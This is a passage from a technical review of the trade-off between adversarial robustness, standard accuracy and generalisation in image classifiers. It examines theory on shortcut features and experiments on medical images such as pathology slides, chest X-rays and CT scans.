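In Tsipras and colleagues' model, overlap between the classes makes the trade-off unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the label alternates along a line in stripes as wide as the largest allowed perturbation. The best ordinary classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs but gets every input wrong under attack. However, a perturbation can move an input into a stripe where the other label is correct, so the altered input is not an adversarial example in the usual sense.

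Yang and colleagues checked whether real photographs overlap like this. For each training image, they found the nearest image with a different label, measuring distance by the largest difference in any single pixel value. On CIFAR10, the closest pair was 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, almost seven times the usual budget. In the three other collections, the closest pairs were at least three times the budget apart after they removed a few duplicates and very noisy images.

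Yang and colleagues proved that if images from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, some classifier labels every image correctly, even after any perturbation smaller than $r$. This classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An image from class A is at distance 0 from A and at least $2r$ from B. After a perturbation smaller than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from A and more than $r$ from B, so the classifier still assigns it to A. They conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic".

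This conclusion is too strong. Two photographs of different dogs will usually also differ by 0.2 at some pixel, so the classes would probably stay separated even with random labels. According to the theorem, a perfect and robust classifier would then still exist for those images, but it would be useless for new ones. The measurements are good evidence against overlap as the explanation for the trade-off on these photographs, but they don't show that robust features alone predict as well as all the features.

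Yang and colleagues did not measure medical images, but Konz and Mazurowski found that medical images with different labels can be much more alike than everyday images with different labels. A perturbation budget of one grey level may still be too small to make the classes overlap. When specialists give the same scan different diagnoses, however, the classes overlap however small the budget is.

The experiments also showed that at least some of the lost accuracy came from the training procedure. The adversarially trained CIFAR10 network overfitted. It classified 99.8% of its training images correctly but only 83.5% of new ones, a gap of 16 points, compared with 6 for ordinary training. Yang and colleagues added dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On photographs of house numbers, dropout raised a TRADES network's standard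 accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Ordinary training with dropout still had a higher standard accuracy, at 96.7%.

### How correct extra data can make a model worse

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) explain that limited training data can cause robust training to reduce accuracy, even when the ideal model is both accurate and robust.

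Their simplest example predicts a number from three inputs, $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2+\theta_3x_3$, where the true values of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are 1 and 0. The only training case is (0, 0, 1), which gives information only about $\theta_3$. Many training methods favour the smallest weights that fit the data, so here they would set $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ to 0. If the case (1, 1, 0) is added with its correct answer, 1, the smallest weights that fit become $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = 0.5$. The error in $\theta_1$ falls from 1 to 0.5, but the error in $\theta_2$ rises from 0 to 0.5. If $x_2$ has more than three times the variance of $x_1$, the predictions get worse overall, even though the added case was correct. In adversarial training, the added cases are altered copies of the training images.

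With enough data, the weights would settle at their true values and adversarial training would no longer reduce standard accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy on CIFAR10 did shrink as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had seen nearly the opposite: adversarial training improved standard accuracy when data were scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits, and reduced it when data were plentiful. Both results may be right. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues in which, for small perturbations, the loss first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks. It is unclear where a typical medical dataset would fall in this pattern.

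If the trade-off comes from having too little data, unlabelled images may help. In robust self-training, the developer trains an ordinary model on the labelled images, uses it to label many more, and then trains a robust model on both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in their linear model with unlimited unlabelled data, this method eliminates the loss of ordinary accuracy caused by robust training. On CIFAR10, with 500,000 extra photographs, it eliminated about half of that loss.

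| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack (8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra photographs | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with extra photographs | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The robust model was still 4.6 points less accurate than an ordinary model trained with the same extra photographs. The method should suit hospitals, which tend to have many more stored scans than expert labels. However, the first model's mistakes, including any reliance on the wrong patterns, could pass into the labels used to train the second.

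Raghunathan and colleagues argue that because the perturbations are imperceptible, people are already accurate and robust classifiers, so the trade-off must disappear with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues reply that models outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use brittle features that people ignore.

In medicine, the trade-off probably depends on where the label comes from. If the label is a radiologist's reading of the same X-ray, what the radiologist can see is enough, in principle, to predict it. If the label comes from a biopsy or the patient's later outcome, the image may contain faint signs of disease that no radiologist uses, and a robust model might have to ignore them.

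### Newer theory on small budgets

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, ask how far robustness can move the boundary between two classes if the classifier can take any shape. Let $A_0$ be the set of inputs that the most accurate classifier labels as diseased, and $A_\varepsilon$ the corresponding set for the most robust one. Under mild conditions on the data, the distance between the two sets, measured where they disagree most, is at most

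$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ if the boundary has corners,} \qquad C\varepsilon\ \text{ if it is smooth.}$$

The loss of accuracy therefore vanishes as the perturbation budget shrinks. This fits the invented numbers above, where there was no reason to abandon the weak features when the budget was small. It also supports Nakkiran's earlier argument that some trade-offs arise only because the classifier is too simple.

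For images, however, the guarantee is weak. The constant $C$ typically grows with the number of inputs, which is very large for an image. The version of the theorem for limited data also requires between $\varepsilon^{-1.5d}$ and $\varepsilon^{-3d}$ cases for $d$ inputs. With ten inputs and a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is between $10^{15}$ and $10^{30}$ cases.

Unlimited data don't always prevent a loss of standard accuracy either. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn to classify from examples in their input. It proves that, outside one special case, adversarial training with any positive budget lowers standard accuracy by a fixed amount, however large the data set. That amount may depend on the budget, so the proof is compatible with Morris and colleagues' result.

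### The invented classifiers at two new hospitals

So far, the new cases have come from the same source. The same invented numbers can also illustrate what can happen if the classifiers move to two other hospitals. At the first, a new scanner erases the weak features and leaves only noise. At the second, the strong feature is no longer related to the disease because it was a hospital marker. The table adds a classifier that combines all the features in the best way for the original hospital.

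| Test cases | Weak features only | All features | Strong feature only (robust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 99.9% | 99.9% | 90% |
| Original hospital, attack with budget 0.6 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 90% |
| New scanner erases the weak features | 50% | 61% | 90% |
| Marker no longer tracks the disease | 99.9% | 99.8% | 50% |

The robust classifier does much better than the other classifier at the first hospital, but worse by just as large a margin at the second. If the second hospital put the marker mainly on healthy patients, the robust classifier could do worse than guessing.

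Accuracy under attack can't predict which of these will happen, because it only shows that a small change to the input does not reverse the features, not whether the features are related to the disease. Blur and added noise mostly destroy faint patterns, so robust models are likely to do better on tests with corruption shift. But data from a new hospital may differ in both faint and conspicuous patterns.

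### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

The marker in this example is a shortcut feature, a pattern tied to the label in the training data but not to the disease. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) cites earlier work in which models for detecting pneumonia and COVID-19 relied on hospital-specific markers and then performed poorly at new hospitals. If one hospital treats sicker patients than another, a model can guess the diagnosis from the marker without using the lungs in the image.

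A chest drain could work in the same way. Doctors insert this tube to treat a collapsed lung, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" may also show a drain. A model that learned to find the tube would do well on a test set full of treated patients but could miss the untreated ones, who need help most.

A change of one grey level per pixel can't hide the bright letter of a marker or the tube of a drain, but it might cancel a faint texture. Markers and drains are therefore robust features in the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, and adversarial training shouldn't stop a model from using them as shortcuts. But it could well reduce the model's reliance on faint signs of the hospital, such as its scanner's noise pattern.

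### Why robust training can increase reliance on a shortcut

Moayeri and colleagues go further and argue that adversarial training can make a model use shortcuts more. They study linear regression, which predicts a number $Y$ as a weighted sum of input features. Only the "core" features affect $Y$, but shortcut features are correlated with them. For weights $\theta$, the expected squared error under the worst attack is

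$$L(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80,\quad c_2 = 1-c_1^2.$$

Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the ordinary squared error without an attack, and $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$ is the most that the attacker can change the prediction. The best weights use only core features when there is no attack, but an attack can make smaller weights preferable even if they slightly increase the ordinary error.

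The right measure of the weights' size depends on how the attacker is limited. Suppose a shortcut is nearly a copy of a core feature. The model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the shortcut, or it can split the weight between them. If the shortcut has three times the scale of the core feature, it needs only a third of the weight to have the same effect on the output. The table gives $\|\theta\|_q$ for each choice, again with invented numbers.

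| Limit on the attack | Core only (1, 0) | Split, equal scale (0.5, 0.5) | Split, shortcut three times as large (0.5, 0.17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Euclidean size | 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Each feature separately | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

When the attacker has a total budget, splitting the weight between core and shortcut features helps whatever the shortcut's scale, because the attacker has to spread the budget over more features. When the limit applies to each feature separately, the attacker can change the shortcut without changing the core feature any less, so splitting helps only if the shortcut is larger than the core feature. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three shortcut features. When they then disturbed the correlation between shortcut and core features, performance fell more in models that used all the features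 than in models that used only the core ones.

Most attacks on medical images limit the change to each pixel separately, so the condition on scale matters most. A bright marker beside a faint lesion may meet this condition. The model also makes the simplifying assumption that shortcut and core features occupy different parts of the input, which is reasonable for a marker in the corner of an X-ray but not for a scanner's effect on the whole image.

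### Twenty robust models and their backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues tested the idea on twenty adversarially trained networks. These were ResNets of two sizes, trained on ImageNet with either a Euclidean or a per-pixel limit on the perturbation, and with five budgets for each limit. All the tests used everyday photographs, some of them edited, and the main shortcut was the background.

One test compared the networks' accuracy on objects pasted onto a background from the same class with their accuracy on objects pasted onto a random background. In another, the networks had to tell land birds from water birds. In the training pictures, 95% of the birds were in front of a matching background, and the test measured how much accuracy dropped when the background didn't match. The table gives the number of robust networks that lost more accuracy than an ordinary network of the same size.

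| Test | Euclidean limit | Per-pixel limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random backgrounds | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Birds on the wrong background | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The evidence is strong for the Euclidean limit and weak for the per-pixel limit, where the result is close to chance. The networks in each column differ only in size and budget, so they are not ten independent trials. With random backgrounds, the larger ResNet with the highest Euclidean budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary one. This is an extreme case, because the network's standard accuracy on ImageNet had already fallen from 75.8% to 56.1%. With a per-pixel budget of 1/255, standard accuracy was 72.1%.

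Two further tests distinguish the effect of image corruption from that of a change of setting. On photographs with added noise or blur, the robust networks' accuracy fell roughly as much as expected from their lower standard accuracy. On photographs of household objects taken in people's homes, it fell by more than expected. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the extra loss to shortcuts that no longer work in the new setting. This is plausible, but the household photographs also show objects from unusual angles, and robust networks might be worse at recognising those.

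Shortcuts also improved robustness directly. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR10 photographs so that the colour usually indicated the class, then trained networks on them using standard training. Networks trained with a more reliable tint were more accurate under attack, as long as the test photographs were tinted in the same way. A hospital that tested a model only on its own X-rays could therefore mistake reliance on a marker for genuine robustness.

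### When adversarial training weakens a shortcut

In some of Moayeri and colleagues' additional tests, networks trained with a per-pixel limit relied on backgrounds less than ordinary networks did, which their theory can't explain. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, offer a possible reason. They model one core and one shortcut feature, each forming two bell-shaped clusters, and measure how easy a feature is to use by

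$$m = \mu^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the distance of each cluster's centre from zero and $\Sigma$ describes the spread. Clusters that are far apart compared with their spread have a large $m$. To make the mathematics manageable, they replace adversarial training with two steps: train a classifier, then train a second one on data perturbed against the first.

When the shortcut almost always matches the label and is easier to use than the core feature, the perturbations make the second classifier less accurate on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. This agrees with Moayeri and colleagues. But with a per-pixel limit on the perturbations, accuracy on such data can rise if the shortcut is only moderately reliable or if the core feature is easier to use. Simulations of full adversarial training showed the same pattern.

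The effect of adversarial training on a chest X-ray model could depend on the disease. A large collection of fluid around the lung is easy to see, and robust training might steer a model towards it and away from a hospital marker. For a small nodule, the marker may be the easier feature, and robust training might make the model rely on it more. This is an extrapolation, because Wang and colleagues tested only artificial inputs with two numbers each, mostly with a tiny perturbation budget. They also note that in real images it remains difficult to measure how easy a feature is to use.

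## Experiments with robustness and generalisation on medical images

In most experiments on medical images, adversarial training has reduced standard accuracy, by anything from an undetectable amount to about 12 percentage points. Its benefits depend on how the test images differ from the training images. One team found very large gains on images artificially blurred or otherwise degraded. On slides from hospitals not included in the training data, robustly trained pathology models have been slightly less accurate than ordinary ones, although much harder to attack.

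### Equal accuracy can hide unequal robustness

The title of Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, suggests a trade-off, but by "generalizability" they mean standard accuracy, and they trained no model to resist attack. They compared six ordinary networks. Three sorted skin photographs into ten kinds of lesion, using a collection of 1,300 images. The other three outlined structures in brain MRI scans, using 27 scans in all. The score for outlining is the Dice overlap,

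$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|},$$

where $A$ is the region that the network marks and $B$ is the correct region. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

The team used black-box attacks, computing the perturbations on separately trained networks. They also tested images with random noise, matched to the attacked images in structural similarity. The table gives accuracy for the skin classifiers and Dice for the MRI networks.

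| Network | Unaltered | Random noise | Attacked (average) | Drop under attack, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 (skin) | 0.710 | 0.693 | 0.641 | 6.9 |
| InceptionV4 (skin) | 0.810 | 0.761 | 0.633 | 17.7 |
| MobileNet (skin) | 0.800 | 0.647 | 0.564 | 23.6 |
| SegNet (MRI) | 0.842 | 0.595 | 0.470 | 37.2 |
| U-Net (MRI) | 0.862 | 0.759 | 0.453 | 40.9 |
| DenseNet (MRI) | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.667 | 19.4 |

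Paschali and colleagues report the drops as percentages, but the figures are percentage points. Relative to their starting accuracy, the skin classifiers lost about 10%, 22% and 30%. The drop reported for MobileNet, 24.55, doesn't match the accuracies given in the paper.

They describe InceptionV3 as losing much less accuracy than the other two skin classifiers. But it started ten points below InceptionV4, and under attack the two ended with almost the same accuracy, 64.1% for InceptionV3 and 63.3% for InceptionV4. This small lead depends on the choice of attacks. Under the one-step gradient-sign attack, InceptionV3 averaged 52% and InceptionV4 43%. Under the other two attacks, InceptionV4 was ahead, with about 73% against 70%. Those two attacks barely lowered InceptionV3's accuracy, so they probably transferred too poorly to test its robustness.

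Comparisons between similarly accurate networks are more informative. U-Net and DenseNet score almost the same on unaltered scans, but under attack DenseNet scores 0.667 and U-Net only 0.453. InceptionV4 and MobileNet differ by one point before the attack and seven points after it. Paschali and colleagues are therefore right that standard accuracy alone can't show which model is more robust. But these results don't suggest that robustness reduces accuracy, since DenseNet is about the best MRI network on both unaltered and attacked scans. Showing that it does would require training the same network with and without a defence.

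They also propose adversarial examples as a cheaper way to find a model's weaknesses than collecting a diverse test set. However, the table shows that U-Net handled random noise much better than SegNet but scored slightly lower under attack. If accuracy under attack doesn't predict how two networks rank on noisy scans, it may not predict how they rank on scans from another hospital either.

### A training set with only non-robust features

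In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues made the missing comparison on five MedMNIST collections: tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal OCT scans, CT slices of organs, and breast ultrasound. They first asked how much non-robust features help to classify medical images.

They repeated Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment. For each training image that an ordinary network classified correctly, they picked a random class and used 100 steps of PGD, with a budget of 4/255, to alter the image so that the network assigned it to that class. They then trained a second network on the altered images with the new labels, so it had to learn mainly from the perturbations.

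On unaltered images with their correct labels, the second network reached a balanced accuracy of 59.2% for tissue slides (11% by chance) and 81.6% for pneumonia X-rays (50% by chance). Non-robust features therefore carry information about the diagnosis. The random labels may still have conveyed a little visible information, as in the original experiment on photographs, but so little could hardly explain results this far above chance.

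### Large gains on degraded images

Mouton's team then used the same budget of 4/255 to train networks with TRADES, which penalises any change in a model's answer under attack. They compared these with ordinary networks of the same design on the original test images and on MedMNIST-C, which applies noise, blur, JPEG compression, contrast changes and other artificial distortions to those images. The table gives balanced accuracy for the two collections with the largest reported changes.

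| Images and training | Standard | Corrupted (average) | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% | about 0% |
| Tissue slides, adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| Retinal OCT, ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% | about 0% |
| Retinal OCT, adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% | 59.0% |

Across the five collections, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 2 to 12 points, but on most of them it raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points. Doubling the perturbation budget to 8/255 lowered standard accuracy slightly further and left the pattern the same. This is the best evidence so far that a single change to a medical classifier's training can lower standard accuracy while raising out-of-distribution accuracy.

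In the pneumonia collection, unlike the others, the adversarially trained network did not have the highest accuracy on corrupted X-rays, and the network trained only on non-robust features did well. A pattern that an adversarial perturbation can reverse may therefore still survive blur and noise. Mouton's team attribute the ordinary networks' poor results on corrupted images to their reliance on non-robust features. This explanation is reasonable for the other collections, but the pneumonia results show that it can't be a general rule.

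The ordinary networks scored very low on corrupted images. Their 27.7% on OCT scans is barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) tested ordinary ResNets on the same tissue collection and found much smaller losses. They measured how likely a network was to stay correct under random corruption. For a ResNet-18 with 90.7% standard accuracy, this was 40% for motion blur, 66% for images out of focus, and 63% and 77% for the two directions of brightness change. The networks and corruptions differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the size of the benefit depends heavily on how the experimenter degrades the images.

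The images were also only 32 × 32 pixels, so they had little fine detail to begin with. Mouton's team note that they tested no data from independent sources and trained no networks on degraded images, though such training might narrow the gap. This last limit matters a great deal to hospitals because training on blurred or noisy copies takes much less computation than adversarial training.

### Simpler ways to prepare for degraded images

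In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) compared adversarial training with methods that use altered copies of the training images. They used 6,432 chest X-rays, 9,173 mammograms and 3,119 frames from lung ultrasound videos. They made shifted test data by raising the contrast of the images and, for ultrasound, also by lowering it.

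Adversarial training alone left the X-ray and ultrasound models sensitive to the change in contrast. This is unsurprising, because a contrast change can be far larger than the perturbations used in training. Stretching the contrast by 20% around mid-grey, for example, moves a pixel at level 200 by about 14 levels. Training on images with altered contrast worked much better. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues therefore combined the two methods in one loss:

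$$-\ln p_y(x+\delta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(p(x),\, p(g(x)),\, p(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is the adversarial perturbation and $g$ changes the contrast. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the model's three probability distributions differ, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

The combined method kept good standard accuracy on X-rays and mammograms and lost a little on ultrasound. On X-rays, adversarial training alone was still 3 to 5 points more accurate than the combined method under strong attacks. The contrast results are weaker evidence of generalisation than they seem, because the combined method trained on the same kind of contrast change that the test used. They show that a developer can prepare a model for a known change, but a new scanner may introduce unexpected changes.

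Mai and Hall (2025), in *Noise Injection*, tested whether training with random noise, without any adversarial attack, helps a classifier generalise to X-rays from other sources. They trained a classifier to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia using 509 X-rays from one Spanish hospital network, adding four kinds of noise at random. They then tested it on 97 X-rays from the same network and 849 from four collections in the United States and Germany.

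| Training | AUROC, same source | AUROC, other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 0.886 | 0.827 |
| With noise | 0.858 | 0.879 |

These are averages over 31 training runs. Mouton's team found a similar pattern of lower accuracy on familiar data and higher accuracy elsewhere, but here the unfamiliar images come from other hospitals and the training used no adversarial examples. This kind of gain may therefore not require adversarial training. Testing whether computed perturbations do any better than random ones would require a third classifier, trained adversarially on the same X-rays.

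### Pathology slides from an unseen hospital

In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) measured how well a robust model's accuracy on unaltered images and its resistance to attack carry over to a new hospital. They trained ResNet-50 networks to recognise cancer in tissue images from four hospitals, then tested them on images from a hospital not used in training. They trained the robust networks with a budget of 2/255, using either an equal mix of unaltered and PGD images or TRADES. The table gives accuracy averaged over four runs, with AutoAttack as the attack.

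| Test images | Ordinary | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals, unaltered | 97.5% | 95.3% | 93.6% |
| Unseen hospital, unaltered | 93.6% | 91.4% | 90.5% |
| Training hospitals, attacked | 0.4% | 83.3% | 85.9% |
| Unseen hospital, attacked | 0.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

On unaltered images, PGD training lowered accuracy by 2.2 points at the training hospitals and 2.1 points at the unseen hospital. TRADES lowered it by 3.9 and 3.1 points respectively. Robust training therefore neither helped nor hindered the networks' generalisation to the unseen hospital. The drops at the unseen hospital are uncertain because accuracy there varied between runs with a standard deviation of about two points.

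Resistance to attack only partly carried over. Accuracy under attack fell by 22 percentage points for PGD training and 18 for TRADES, though it remained far above the ordinary network's 0.1%. A hospital that relies on the developer's figures could therefore overestimate its network's accuracy under attack by about 20 points.

Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that accuracy held up because the difference between hospitals resembles a change in pixel values, which robust training prepares a network for. If that were the main reason, the robust networks should have lost less accuracy between hospitals than the ordinary one. The network trained with PGD lost 3.9 points, the same as the ordinary network, and the one trained with TRADES lost 3.1, so the data offer little support for this explanation.

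They also tested a defence with a mathematical guarantee, called randomised smoothing. The classifier reads many copies of an image, each with added random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and averages its answers. If the most likely class gets an average probability $p_A$ and the next one $p_B$, no perturbation with a Euclidean size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

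can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. When the network moved between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same objects, the average $R$ fell by only about 6%. The corresponding loss at the unseen hospital was about four times as large. The guarantee is still valid for each image, but it covers smaller perturbations there.

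Robust training did more damage on everyday images. On pictures in an artistic style not seen in training, the ordinary network was 80.2% accurate, compared with 75.3% for the network trained with PGD and 72.3% for the one trained with TRADES. Alhamoud and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which robustly trained networks were better starting points for further training on images from a new task. A hospital with some labelled scans of its own might therefore benefit from starting with a robust network, but this experiment didn't test that.

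The tissue result appears to conflict with the 21-point gain that Mouton's team found on corrupted tissue slides. The simplest explanation is that there was less to gain at the new hospital, where the ordinary network lost only four points, whereas the artificial corruptions caused a 64-point drop. The two experiments also used different tissue, networks and budgets. Even so, they show why a gain under corruption shift is poor evidence for a gain under site shift.

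### Two cancers and two kinds of network

In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained models for two tasks, distinguishing three types of kidney cancer and distinguishing two types of stomach cancer. The training data came from 897 kidney patients and 191 stomach patients in a public collection. The researchers tested the models on other patients, 249 for each task, from Aachen in Germany and Bern in Switzerland. The table gives AUROC on the test patients' unaltered slides.

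| Task and network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney, ResNet | 0.960 | 0.954 |
| Kidney, vision transformer | 0.958 | 0.938 |
| Stomach, ResNet | 0.782 | 0.754 |
| Stomach, vision transformer | 0.768 | 0.737 |

Adversarial training lowered the score in all four cases. The drop for the kidney ResNet is well within the variation between runs, but the other three are larger. Together with the results from the unseen hospital, this makes it unlikely that adversarial training generally improves a pathology model's accuracy at new sites. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues compare these models only on outside patients, so their results can't show whether the drop was larger there than on familiar data.

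At a budget of 0.0015, less than half a grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1, PGD reduced the AUROC of the ordinary kidney ResNet to 0.429, but that of the adversarially trained ResNet only to 0.932. The ordinary transformer kept an AUROC of 0.827. Choosing a transformer for the kidney task therefore gave much of the protection of adversarial training without reducing accuracy on unaltered slides. This advantage shrank as the budget grew. At a budget of 0.1, PGD changed the transformer's answer on 61% of slide images, nearly as many as for the ResNet.

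Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained a ResNet against PGD and found that it also resisted four other attacks that limit the size of the perturbation, with success rates of at most 7% at the same budget. It did not resist AdvDrop, which removes detail from an image instead of adding noise, and which succeeded 69% to 76% of the time. The paper's claim that adversarial training requires precise knowledge of the attack therefore seems too strong, since the defence extended to new ways of searching for a small perturbation, though not to a different kind of change.

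### Separate settings for clean and attacked images

The strongest claim that robustness need not reduce accuracy comes from Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, a different team from the Han and colleagues who attacked ECGs. They blame the usual loss on batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales each internal value $z$:

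$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{s} + b.$$

During training, $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of that value over a batch of images, and the network learns $\gamma$ and $b$. Unaltered and attacked images produce different values inside the network, so a single set of $\mu$, $s$, $\gamma$ and $b$ may suit neither. Dual batch normalisation uses one set of batch normalisation layers for unaltered images and another for attacked images, with the same weights for both in the rest of the network.

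With a single set, adversarial training clearly lowered AUROC on two small collections, of 917 knee MRI scans and 888 chest CT scans. The loss was smaller on CheXpert, a collection from which the team used 191,027 chest X-rays for training. This fits the theory that the cost partly reflects a shortage of data. With dual normalisation, the team found no significant difference from ordinary training on any of the three. The 2020 preprint of the same paper gives these AUROC values for the chest X-rays:

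| Finding | Ordinary training | Adversarial, dual normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.798 | 0.853 |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 0.937 | 0.927 |
| Consolidation | 0.918 | 0.936 |
| Pneumonia | 0.857 | 0.794 |
| Atelectasis | 0.808 | 0.818 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.865 | 0.791 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.912 | 0.931 |

The average is about the same for both, but the test set had only 202 X-rays, and the team counted a difference as significant only if $p$ was below 0.001. A fall of 0.074 for collapsed lung did not meet that threshold. The experiment could easily have missed a loss of accuracy that would matter to patients, so the lack of a significant difference is not strong evidence that the two are equally accurate.

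A more serious difficulty is that the network preserves its accuracy with layers trained on unaltered images but gets its robustness from layers trained on attacked images. Somebody has to choose which set to use for each incoming X-ray without knowing whether it has been altered. A detector could make the choice, but then the defence would be only as good as the detector. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also tried dual normalisation on kidney cancer slides and found that it gave no more protection than ordinary adversarial training. Its AUROC on unaltered slides was 0.946, slightly below both alternatives.

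Han, Nebelung and colleagues also tested their models on 22,433 X-rays from another institution. The network with dual normalisation nearly matched the ordinary network and did better than the adversarially trained network with a single set of normalisation layers. But it was slightly worse than the ordinary network at recognising an enlarged heart, oedema and atelectasis, although it had scored higher on two of these three on X-rays from the original source. For those two findings, its performance seems to have dropped more than the ordinary network's on the new X-rays. This is uncertain because the original test set was small, and the higher scores there may have been due to chance.

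The team suggest that the two collections differ in pixel brightness and that robust training needs more data to generalise, which could both be true. Repeating the comparison with a larger test set from the original hospital would show whether robust chest X-ray models really generalise less well to other collections, or whether they lose about as much performance as an ordinary model, as Alhamoud and colleagues' pathology networks did.

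### A CT model with no measurable cost

Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, found no loss of performance. Their network analyses CT images of a plastic test object rather than diagnosing patients. It rates how confidently a person could see a faint disc in each image and marks the disc's position. Hospitals could use these ratings to find the lowest radiation dose that still gives clear images.

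The team trained the network on unaltered and attacked images in equal parts. Before this adversarial training, an attack that searches for the smallest harmful perturbation changed the rating for 52% of images; afterwards, it succeeded on 7%. When the team also trained the network to resist attacks on its position estimates, the attack succeeded on 13%. The area under a curve that measures both detection and correct location did not change significantly at any radiation dose.

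They also added a fixed set of adversarial images from an earlier version of the network, but this gave no extra robustness. Only perturbations computed afresh during training helped, as one would expect from how adversarial training works.

This is good evidence that the trade-off isn't universal, but the task is unusually favourable. Human observers labelled the images according to what they could see, so the visible part of the image contains nearly everything the network needs. A network predicting biopsy results might lose more accuracy. All the images were also of one plastic object, taken on one scanner. Balli and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may help with other scanners, but they did not test any.

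Some researchers also report training methods that increase robustness without reducing accuracy on unaltered medical images. *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) describes adding a little random noise at several layers of a network while training it to outline structures in CT and ultrasound images. This steers the network away from the frequencies most sensitive to noise. The method improved the outlines on unaltered images and reduced the damage from attacks. Combining it with adversarial training increased robustness further without reducing accuracy. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) offers a possible reason why robust training might reduce accuracy less on medical images. These images have similar backgrounds and anatomy, so slightly perturbed copies may act as useful extra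 training data.

Robust training remains largely untested on MRI scans from new machines, where it could help most, and none of the robust models described here were tested on them. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) compared 14 combinations of task and scanner change, and performance fell in 11 of them. The losses were worst for MRI, moderate for X-rays and minimal for CT. A CT or pathology model that loses little performance on a new scanner has little to gain from robust training, while an MRI model has more.

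### Do robust models rely less on shortcuts?

Moayeri and colleagues' theory predicts that adversarial training can make a model rely more on shortcut features, such as a hospital marker, while Wang and colleagues predict that it can either increase or decrease this reliance. None of the medical experiments above measured reliance on shortcuts before and after adversarial training, and the closest evidence comes from saliency maps.

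In a study by Han, Nebelung and colleagues, six radiologists rated such maps from 0 (no relation to the disease) to 5 (a clear and unambiguous match). Each rated maps for 100 X-rays, 100 MRI images and 100 CT images.

| Images | Ordinary | Adversarial, single normalisation | Adversarial, dual normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Chest CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

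Training with random noise instead of attacks gave much smaller improvements. One radiologist's ratings were 1.14 and 1.35 with noise, compared with 2.14 for the adversarially trained model. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a similar change for skin cancer, with sharper maps that mainly highlight the lesion and its changes in colour.

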